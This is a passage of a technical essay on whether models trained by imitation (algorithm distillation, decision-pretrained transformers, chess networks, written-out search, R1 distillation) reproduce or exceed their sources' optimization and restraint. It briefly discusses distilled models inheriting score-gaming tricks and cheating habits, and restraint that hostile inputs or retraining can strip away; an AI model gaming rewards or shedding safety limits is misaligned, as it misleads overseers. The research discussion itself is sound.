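If the imitator has the complete record, though, the formula reduces to the source's own rule, however uncertain the task is. Ma and colleagues define a source as a rule that turns the full record into action probabilities. UCB, for example, uses only past pulls and payouts, so after a given record its action probabilities are the same for every bandit. P(a | x, M) is then the same for every M, and since the weights add up to 1, the average is UCB's own rule.

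The average matters when the source knows something that the imitator's context leaves out. Suppose a source searched two corridors long ago and found the goal in one of them, and now goes to the correct side 95% of the time. The imitator's context is too short to include the search, and the rest of the record makes it 90% likely that the goal is on the left. The perfect imitator then goes left with probability

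0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If the goal is on the right, the source goes left only 5% of the time, but the imitator goes left 86% of the time. On average, the imitator picks the correct side 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 79% of the time. That is worse than the source, and also worse than always going left, which would be correct 90% of the time. The imitator's log-loss is 0.40 per choice, twice the 0.20 of a predictor that knows where the goal is. More training can't reduce this loss, because the context doesn't contain the goal's location.

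A history can also leave out other agents' experience. In the dark-room histories of Laskin and colleagues, each A3C agent's record omitted the experience of the 99 others it learned from. When one of the others found the goal, the agent began walking toward it, though nothing in its own record showed why. To its imitator, the agent looks partly like a learner and partly like an expert that already knows where the goal is.

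### A guarantee and a warning

Real imitators have a limited number of records to learn from. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, bound the difference between such a model's expected total reward J and that of its target. The target is the teacher's behavior averaged over whatever the teacher knows and the imitator doesn't, as in the corridor example. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

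|J(imitator) − J(target)| ≤ c T² √R × (√(log(NT/δ) / n) + √ε).

- T is the number of steps in a run, and c is a fixed constant.
- n is the number of recorded runs.
- N, the covering number, counts the noticeably different policies that the model can represent. A more flexible model needs more data.
- R, the distribution ratio, measures how far the target's own runs would differ from the runs in the training data. It equals 1 if they have the same distribution.
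- ε measures how far the target is from the best policy that the model can represent.

In algorithm distillation, the source is both the target and the program that gathered the data, so R is 1. As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero and only the ε term remains.

The bound limits how much better than the source an imitator can be, as well as how much worse. Lin and colleagues warn that if the source performs badly, we can't expect the learned algorithm to perform well, however many runs it trains on, since more runs only make it a more accurate copy of the source.

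Byrnes's doubt about transformers is in effect a claim that ε is large when the source is a deep network learning over millions of updates. Lin and colleagues show that ε can be small for simpler sources such as UCB-VI, which extends UCB to tasks with several steps and a modest number of situations. They construct a transformer that reproduces a slightly randomized version of UCB-VI with 2H + 8 layers, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20-step episodes, the transformer has 48 layers whether the record contains ten episodes or a thousand, although longer records require wider layers. This doesn't settle Byrnes's case, because UCB-VI can recalculate its estimates from the whole record at any time, while a deep Q-network's weights depend on a long chain of updates.

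The guarantee is too loose to predict how much data an engineer needs. For bandits whose payouts depend on a few features of each arm, the estimate of log N grows as T^3.5, which is ten million when T is 100 pulls. With every other constant set to 1, the bound falls below one unit of reward per pull only after more than 10¹¹ recorded runs. Ma and colleagues trained imitators that performed about as well as UCB on 1,000 bandits.

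### Learning from the best action

An engineer can get around the warning by changing the target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which they train as follows:

1. Draw a task and record some interactions with it. The actions can be random, or they can come from a learning algorithm.
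2. Pick a situation in the task and find the best action there, which is possible during training because the researchers know the task.
3. Train the model by log-loss to predict this best action from the situation and the recorded interactions.

The model uses the recorded actions only as evidence about the task and never learns to predict them. In the averaging formula, P(a | x, M) is now 1 if a is the best action in task M and 0 otherwise. The perfect imitator therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given the record. If there is a 90% chance that the goal is on the left, it goes left 90% of the time.

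This rule is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. It explores without being instructed to, because it still tries the right-hand corridor 10% of the time. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that as the record grows, the weights concentrate on the true task and performance improves. Lee and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly.

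Trained networks fit only approximately, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) distinguishes the exact posterior sampling that the classical theory describes from what such models do in practice. Lee and colleagues' results are at least consistent with the theory. On bandits with five arms and up to 500 pulls, their model did as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. In a dark room with 100 squares, they gave it records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1. It scored 61.5 on goals that were not in its training data.

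The model can also do better than the algorithm that gathered its data. In another experiment, the arms' payouts depended on a few features that were the same in every task, but the data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored them. The trained model clearly outperformed that algorithm and nearly matched one that had the features from the start.

Theory predicts an advantage of this kind. With A arms, d features and K pulls, the bound on lost reward is proportional to √(AK) for the algorithm that gathered the data and to d√K for the model, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 arms and five features, √A is about 32, so the model's bound is about a sixth as large. The model has learned from many tasks which payout patterns occur, while the data-gathering algorithm also allowed for many that never do.

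Lee and colleagues also tried suboptimal labels. They trained PPO agents on 80 dark-room tasks for 1,000 episodes each, took the contexts from these agents' records and used the actions of a PPO-trained policy as labels. The resulting model performed about as well as the one with optimal labels, and better than algorithm distillation. Algorithm distillation trains a model to predict the agent's next action, while this method trains it to predict what a PPO agent would do after training, leaving out the slow learning in between.

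Random data can make the target harder to learn, even though it doesn't change the target. Suppose the target gives one action probability 1 at each step, and the random data contains that action half the time. Over 20 steps, R is 2²⁰, or about a million, so Lin and colleagues' guarantee requires about a million times as many runs. They note that a good data-gathering algorithm can reduce R.

Whether an imitator is moderate depends far more on the labels than on the data in the context. Log-loss doesn't depend on the score, but choosing the best action for each label already maximizes the score. In the ten-plan example, the best action by the stated score is always the extreme plan. If the record makes it 90% likely that this plan has the highest score, the perfect imitator takes it 90% of the time, and once the scores are certain, it takes it every time. This is true even if the people or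 programs that gathered the data never tried that plan.

### Guesses mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why training on complete demonstrations by an expert who knows the task can fail even with perfect predictions. One of its examples has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. In the record, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

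If a perfect imitator doesn't know where the prize is, it opens a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, because in its training data the prize was always in the box that someone opened, but half the time the box contains a frog.

The source never gets a frog, and the imitator predicts every action in the record as well as possible, so its divergence from the source is zero. Cohen and Hutter's bound on things the source never does still doesn't rule out the imitator getting a frog, because the bound assumes that the world responds to the imitator as it does to the source. That assumption is false here, since the source's choice depends on the contents of the boxes and the imitator's doesn't.

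The same thing can happen with a more serious action. Suppose an expert knows which buildings are empty, floods those 95% of the time to test their drains, and never floods occupied ones. If an imitator lacks the knowledge that made this safe, and its context leaves a 10% chance that a building is empty, it floods 9.5% of the occupied buildings it meets in that context.

The mistake can grow over time. When the expert takes action a and the result is o, the probability that the task is θ should change in proportion to

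P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The first factor arises because an expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knows. When the imitator acts for itself, its choice is not evidence about the task, so only the second factor should count. A model trained on the expert's records still uses both.

Ortega and colleagues work this out for a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. Using only the result, the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to

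0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

If the imitator also treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

So a failure has raised the estimate for arm 3. Each further failure doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, although it should cut them to a third.

In the first of three simulated runs, this imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, collected five payouts and never tried the best arm. It found the best arm in the second run but favored a wrong one again in the third. When Ortega and colleagues left out the factor for the imitator's own actions, which turns the method into Thompson sampling, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

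A learner's history avoids this problem if the imitator sees all of it. The learner didn't know the task either, so P(a | θ) is the same for every task and cancels out. This is another reason to expect algorithm distillation to work better than expert distillation. In the dark rooms, the imitators of experts may have treated their own walk toward a square as a sign that the goal was there.

Lee and colleagues' theory requires the recorded actions to depend only on what the record shows, a condition they call compliance. Their proof even uses the effect that Ortega and colleagues warn about. In tasks with several steps, their theoretical model treats its own actions as an expert's, and so as clues about the task, until the episode ends. This keeps it to one guess about the task for the whole episode, as posterior sampling requires. The episode then joins the record as ordinary data.

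To prevent the mistake, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the model is trained on that answer with log-loss. The context contains the model's own actions, so the model learns that they don't reflect the expert's knowledge of the task. The expert must be available throughout training, because a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. Ortega and colleagues add that the mistake is negligible in many domains, since the observations often reveal the task anyway.

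When the hidden fact is who is acting, an imitator that treats its own actions as clues can be quite accurate. In the earlier example of a record that is nine tenths human and one tenth optimized source, the imitator's first choice is the extreme plan 9.5% of the time. Only the optimized source would make that choice, so the imitator then takes the extreme plan 95% of the time from then on. After an ordinary first choice, the chance that it takes the extreme plan next falls to about 0.5%. This reproduces the mixture correctly, provided the world responds in the same way to the human and the optimized source, but it also means that one extreme action is likely to be followed by more.

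### Changing the record

An engineer can also keep algorithm distillation as it is and change the histories.

Laskin and colleagues thinned the training records. They trained a single-copy A3C agent on each of 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes and kept every tenth episode, which left 200 per task. Deleting the other episodes made the records show a faster learner than the A3C agents that produced them. The imitator copied that faster learner, and it learned much faster than A3C.

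This can't continue indefinitely, because the source's behavior depends on what happened in the deleted episodes. If it found the key in one of them, the next episode in the record shows it going straight to the key, though nothing earlier in the record reveals where the key is. An imitator can only average over the squares where the key might be. If the researchers had kept only the last episode of each history, they would have had an expert's record, and imitators of experts barely learn.

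In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, the program that stands in for a learner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise heads for the goal, which it already knows. The value of ε starts at 1, so every action is random at first, then falls a little after each action and stays at 0 for the last tenth of the data.

The averaging formula suggests why a model trained on these histories learns to search. Suppose it has visited 30 of the 81 squares in Dark Room without a reward. If all goals are equally common, each of the other 51 squares has about a 2% chance of being the goal. Averaging over these possible goals sends the model toward unvisited squares, although the program never needed to seek them out. The early moves are almost random, so they provide little false evidence.

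In a second set of experiments, the noise never fell to zero, so even the best play in the data was poor. The imitators still scored much higher than the best policy in the data: 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in Dark Key-to-Door, and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze.

Exact copying can't explain these scores, because a perfect imitator would copy the remaining noise too. The model may have continued the downward trend in the noise past the end of the data, or it may have favored the most likely action. Suppose a program picks at random from five actions half the time and takes the right one otherwise. It takes the right action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so a model that imitates it but always takes the most likely action makes no mistakes. In the ten-plan example, an imitator that did this would never take the extreme plan if it learned from the cautious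 source, and would always take it if it learned from the optimized source.

The model still needs examples of good behavior from its source. In Dark Key-to-Door, when the source policy earned 30% of the best possible score, its imitator outperformed it but struggled to find the door, which the policy itself rarely reached. With a policy at 15%, the imitator failed to learn effectively. The imitators did best when the noise faded over 2,000 episodes. Fading it over 200 probably left too little exploration in the data, and fading it over 10,000 probably made the improvement too gradual to show up within the context.

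A third method is to select whole histories. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 100 PPO agents on each task and graded their learning histories. A history's grade was higher if the agent scored well on average, improved a lot between its worst and best episodes, and had only small setbacks. The probability of keeping a history rose linearly with its grade, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They repeated the draw until the new dataset was as large as the original, so good histories could appear several times.

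On four tasks of the dark-room type, filtering raised the average reward of algorithm distillation by 8.8% and that of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer by 11.9%. When 30% of the histories came from agents acting at random, algorithm distillation gained 27.8% on average, and 90.7% in Dark Room alone. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the results ranged from a slight loss to a 141% gain, the latter for a method that also plans. Chen and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the small differences mean little, but the gains on the noisy data are large and easy to explain.

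Filtering can also make a lucky source look as if it had inside knowledge. Suppose someone who doesn't know where the prize is opens one of the two boxes at random, and an engineer deletes every run that ended with a frog. The remaining record is identical to the expert's. A perfect imitator trained on it predicts a prize with certainty but still finds a frog half the time. Chen and colleagues' filter is much gentler because it grades a whole course of learning, but it too favors agents that happened to search in the right place early on.

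### Which process the imitator copies

The name of the program that produced the raw data is therefore a poor guide to what the model imitates.

| Training data | Process that the perfect imitator copies | What the source knows and the imitator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full histories, with a full context | The learner itself | Nothing |
| Full histories, with a short context | The learner, averaged over its forgotten experience | Whatever has dropped out of the context |
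| Every tenth episode | A learner that makes ten episodes' progress in one | What happened in the deleted episodes |
| Noise fading from a program's actions | An informed program that becomes steadily less random | Where the goal is |
| Filtered histories | The learner's better and luckier runs | How the run turned out, which affected whether it was kept |
| Best actions as labels | An agent that maximizes reward in a known task | Which task it is |

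In the last five rows, the imitator copies the source's behavior averaged over the facts the imitator lacks. All six rows use log-loss, so you can't tell from the training objective how much optimization went into the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a formula for a common case. If engineers drop the records with negative rewards and weight the rest by reward, log-loss training fits the model to a distribution in which each record's share is proportional to its original frequency times its reward.

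If every ordinary plan in the ten-plan example scores exactly 5, this weighting raises the extreme plan's share of the cautious source's choices from 1% to about 2%. If engineers train an imitator on the weighted record, collect its choices and weight them again, the odds of the extreme plan double each time. After seven rounds, the imitator takes the extreme plan 56% of the time.

A stricter filter raises the extreme plan's share faster. If engineers keep the top tenth of the records by score, the share rises to 10% in one step. If they keep only the records that score above 5, only the extreme plan remains, and a perfect imitator takes it every time, although the source took it once in a hundred choices. Engineers could instead delete every record of an extreme plan, and an imitator trained on the rest would never take one. But they would have to recognize those plans by something other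 than the score, which ranks them highest.

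## Whether imitating experts and searchers reproduces their optimization

An imitator trained only on a planner's choices can copy the results of optimization without searching. Some records also include the steps of the search, and an imitator trained on those may learn to optimize. The difference matters for moderation because a model that can search may find solutions that the planner never found.

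### Stockfish's judgment without its search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network plays chess if it imitates a searching program but does no search itself. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

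They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters. Each network received a position and a move, and predicted which of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100% contained Stockfish's estimate. The loss was a variant of log-loss that gives some credit for neighboring ranges. During play, the network imitates Stockfish's estimate for each legal move, and a fixed rule does the maximizing by choosing the move with the highest prediction.

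Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks with ordinary log-loss to predict Stockfish's best move. These solved 66% of test puzzles, while networks of the same size that predicted Stockfish's estimates solved 83%. Most of the gap probably comes from the amount of data, since each position has only one best move but about 30 estimates.

In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299, while the Stockfish engine that produced its training data reached 2711. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the lower-rated player is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points in their games. The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks learn partly by imitating the programs' own searches.

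| Program that searches | Its rating | Rating of the network alone | Points the network should get in 100 games against the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 2711 | 2299 | 9 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2292 | 4 |
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1777 | 2 |

All three networks play well, but much strength is lost without the search. Memorization can't explain the strength that remains, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data of Ruoss and colleagues, and their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

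The network also reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested such a network in slow games.

The network lacked some abilities because of how its data represented the game. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the network could not tell a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To address this, they let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%. The network also received no record of earlier positions, so it could not tell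 when a repeated position was about to end the game in a draw.

In this experiment, a network copies the results of a search. Ruoss and colleagues consider such training unlikely to produce a model much better than its source. But an imitator can act like an optimizer without searching. A network that evaluates each legal move once retained most of Stockfish's puzzle-solving ability.

Strong human players are also hard to copy without search. *Chessformer*, a 2026 study of networks that predict people's moves, improved on earlier searchless models by up to 5% for very strong play. It adds that earlier researchers often used search to make up for weak models of strong players. In Go, *Matilda* (2026) found that adding search made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' play but clearly improved predictions of professionals' play. Search can help an imitator predict a source that thinks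 ahead well, so training on log-loss somewhat favors learning to search.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network can do some planning within a single pass through its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such planning in a 15-layer Leela network. An earlier Leela had generated the training games by playing against itself with Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. The network learned by log-loss to predict how the search had divided its visits among the available moves. Its training data included the result of each search but not the continuations the search had examined.

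Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They found traces of the player's second move in the network's computation of the first:

- They replaced the network's activations on the square where the second move would end with activations from a slightly different position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.
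- One component carries information from that square to the square where the first move ends. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, did similar damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple program could read the second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, it managed 15%.

These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which is what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) found that the computations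 for different candidate moves run largely in parallel in a newer Leela network.

So a network that learned only from the outcomes of searches has learned to do some of the searching itself. This supports Krueger's premise that imitating a planner can produce a planner. But the network's planning has to fit into a fixed number of layers, and the ratings in the table suggest that it replaces only a small part of the original search.

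### An imitator more cautious than its source

Krueger fears that an imitator will lose its source's limits, but the Leela network seems to have gained one that its source didn't have.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that Jenner and colleagues used. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. Some of these moves led to checkmate on the next turn. The look-ahead still worked, but the last layers overrode it in favor of quieter moves. Of the puzzles the network "forgot" this way, 57% involved sacrificing a piece, compared with 26% of those it solved.

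Late layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations to reduce the weight it gave to threats, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. It also solved 92.4% of ordinary puzzles, up from 88.6%, though it failed some that it had solved before.

To test whether the caution came from the source, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93% of its visits to the winning move, so a perfect imitator would have made the sacrifice almost every time. Positions like these probably never came up in training. The network had learned to play cautiously, which makes sense in ordinary games, and it did so here even though the search would have attacked.

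This is an example of an imitator with more restraint than the optimizer it copies, but it isn't very reassuring, because the restraint depended on gaps in the training data and a simple change to the activations removed much of it. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a model may have abilities its behavior doesn't reveal, and that unfamiliar or hostile inputs might bring them out.

Training on reward can also bring them out. Miłosz and colleagues had a newer Leela network play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps, rewarding it for winning and penalizing it for giving up moves that the original network had favored. The share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. The highest-rated version gained only about 17 Elo points, plus or minus 8.

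Most of the improvement came from puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the winning move was its second choice. Training promoted some of these moves, but none to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. At least in this short run, reinforcement learning mainly rearranged what the network had already learned from imitation. With no incentive for variety, self-play collapsed to a single opening line.

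Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy only on puzzle solutions, without reward. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any other version, but won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original network and lost 730. Every puzzle contains a winning trick, so this copy probably played as if there were one in positions that had none. Like the expert records in Dark Room, the puzzles showed excellent moves but left out most of the situations the imitator would face.

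### Playing better than every teacher

An imitator can also outplay all of its sources without any search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the text of human chess games from Lichess, one character at a time. They trained separate networks on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks had 50 million parameters and received no reward for winning and no picture of the board.

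The result depended on the sampling temperature τ, a setting that changes how a model turns its predictions into choices. The model usually raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option with its predicted probability, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. With the temperature near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

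Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator could not have done this at a temperature of 1. Suppose k players contribute equally to the record of every position. The imitator then copies their average behavior, and its expected score is

R(imitator) = (1/k) Σ R(player i),

which can't be higher than the best player's score.

A low temperature removes this limit by turning the average into a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the squared probabilities raise this to

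0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) ≈ 73%,

and near 0 it rises to almost 100%. The players' mistakes disappear because they are scattered, while their good moves agree.

The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions where a blunder would have sharply reduced it. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

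Lowering the temperature doesn't give the network a new goal. The network takes the most common move, whether or not it scores best. If half the players fall into the same trap and the rest choose various other moves, the network will fall into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Low temperatures therefore make an imitator more like the consensus of its sources, which can be more or less moderate than the individuals.

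A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on invented facts. Each simulated expert wrote about a fictional world and got some facts wrong. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always took the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

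Abreu and colleagues also describe a way to surpass the sources that doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each is right half the time on an even mix. If each writes 90% of the record on their own subject, a perfect imitator is right

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. The limit proved by Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knew together, such as who someone's mother is and where that woman was born. So an imitator that outscores each of its sources has not necessarily become an optimizer.

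### Search written out as text

The clearest way to teach a model to search is to include the search in its training data. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this in *Beyond A\** (2024) with A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of places it could explore next and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance already traveled and the estimated distance left. Lehnert and colleagues recorded each place that A\* added to the list or explored, with both distances, followed by the final path. They trained transformers with log-loss to generate these records from a description of a maze.

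On more than 90% of new mazes, these models reproduced the entire run of A*, often thousands of symbols long, without error. Models trained only on the final paths did much worse unless they had a lot of training data, even though their answers were about a tenth as long. With 100,000 examples or fewer, the smallest model that wrote out the search clearly beat a much larger model that wrote only paths.

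These models do search when they run. They write each step down, which gets around Byrnes's limit on what a network can do in a single pass, as one of his readers had suggested. But they follow a fixed procedure in a small, artificial language, which is much easier than learning linear algebra from a textbook.

An exact copy of A* explores as many places as A* does. To make the search shorter, Lehnert and colleagues added a selection step:

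1. They trained a model on a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so the model could produce different searches for the same puzzle.
2. They had it solve each training puzzle several times.
3. If an attempt found a best possible solution in fewer symbols than the original record, it replaced that record.
4. They trained the model on the new collection by log-loss, and could then repeat the process.

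"Beyond A*" also uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The final model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*. Its training loss did not include the number of steps. The model became more efficient than its source only because the researchers changed what it imitated by choosing which search records to keep.

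Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used less reliable sources. Their task was the number game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can combine 2, 3, 5 and 10 to reach 49 as 10 × 5 − 3 + 2. Twelve simple search programs produced 500,000 records of their searches, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target.

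A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these records, solved 51% of new problems. The same kind of model trained on a correct, direct solution to every problem solved 26%. The failures in the records therefore helped more than the additional correct answers would have. The search-trained model still scored slightly below the average of its sources. It had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two mistakes per search. Its searches did not closely match those of any one of the twelve programs, so it was not simply copying one of them.

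Imitation had taught the model to search nearly as well as the twelve programs it learned from, and optimization for correct answers took it past them. Gandhi and colleagues trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or with a reward for correct and short ones. The improved models solved 36% of the problems that had remained unsolved, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

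The length of the context still limited the search. In Countdown with five numbers, a record could run to 60,000 symbols, while the model could read only 4,096. A later study, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), reports that Gandhi and colleagues used shortcuts to keep the recorded searches short, which made the searches less successful. A model with a longer context could imitate a more thorough search, so this kind of limit is likely to weaken as contexts grow.

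### Imitating models that learned to reason

In 2025, written-out search became part of mainstream language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to train its model R1 on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Before answering, R1 learned to write long passages of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again.

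DeepSeek then trained smaller models to imitate R1, a practice called distillation. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning, and kept the reasoning only if it led to a correct answer. The smaller models, built by other companies, learned to predict this text by log-loss and got no reward. DeepSeek tested them on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. It also ran reinforcement learning directly on one of the same small models, with 32 billion parameters.

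| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved on an average attempt |
|---|---|
| R1, the source | 79.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 | 72.6% |
| 32-billion-parameter model with its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Imitation kept most of R1's ability and beat direct reinforcement learning on the small model by a wide margin. The comparison favors imitation because R1 is about twenty times larger than the small model and DeepSeek had already trained it. Reinforcement learning had to discover useful ways of reasoning, while the imitator could copy those R1 had found. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that progress beyond existing models may still need larger models and more reinforcement learning.

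R1 involves two optimization processes. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to change R1's weights during training, and R1 searches for a solution in its text when it answers a question. The imitator copies the search, so it can work on problems that R1 never attempted. It does not copy the reinforcement learning, because all its examples come from the finished R1 and none shows R1 improving during training. The search in R1's text also helps explain why imitating a finished expert worked so much better here than in Dark Room, where the experts walked straight to a goal they already knew.

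For moderation, this means a developer can use training without reward to pass on the effects of reinforcement learning, possibly including tricks for getting a high score.

Distillation has since spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this finding from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one early project, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Adding translations gave them 10,750 examples for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model to organize teams of AI agents, using plans written by another OpenAI model.

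People disagree about how much of Chinese AI companies' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

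DeepSeek's experiment partly supports each side. Imitation brought a small model close to a much stronger one at a fraction of the cost, so access to a leading model's outputs can be valuable. But the stronger model was DeepSeek's own, and it had gained its reasoning ability through reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

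## Whether safety limits and bad habits in the data carry over

A developer who trains a small model on a stronger model's answers wants to copy the stronger model's ability, but the answers also reflect its other habits, which may include taking care to avoid damage or cheating when a problem is too hard. The small model can be as moderate as its source only if it copies these habits too. Researchers have measured whether habits carry over from sources that keep to a spending limit, sources that cheat, and texts in which an AI behaves well.

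### A budget for damage

In safe reinforcement learning, an action can have a cost as well as a reward, for example when a robot drives into a hazard. The agent has a budget B for each episode, and its task is to

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ B.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues study imitators that must do this on new tasks with frozen weights. They use five simulated environments. DarkRoom is a 13 × 13 room with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot with a broken sensor notices goals and hazards only when it reaches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots that are penalized whenever they exceed a hidden speed limit.

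An earlier attempt applied algorithm distillation to the histories of PPO-Lagrangian, a learning algorithm that penalizes cost and increases the penalty when cost exceeds its limit. In HalfCheetah, the imitator never incurred any cost, but its return (the total reward in an episode) was negative in every episode, as it was in Ant. In CarGoal, the imitator kept its costs very low but reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

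These imitators' restraint doesn't show that they had learned a limit, because a robot that makes no progress can stay under a speed limit without having learned it. The imitators had also trained on only eight tasks per environment, which may explain some of the failures.

### A teacher that spends carefully

Kwon and colleagues blame the data. The learning histories show an agent improving under one fixed limit, but not how to search cheaply for something hidden or what to do when the budget is nearly gone. They therefore wrote a teacher program that does both. In DarkRoom, it follows these rules:

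1. At each square, it tries a new move with probability 0.1 + 0.9B/15, where B is the remaining budget and 15 is the largest possible one. Otherwise it waits, but never more than twice in a row. With 15 left it always tries something new, and with 1 left it does so 16% of the time.
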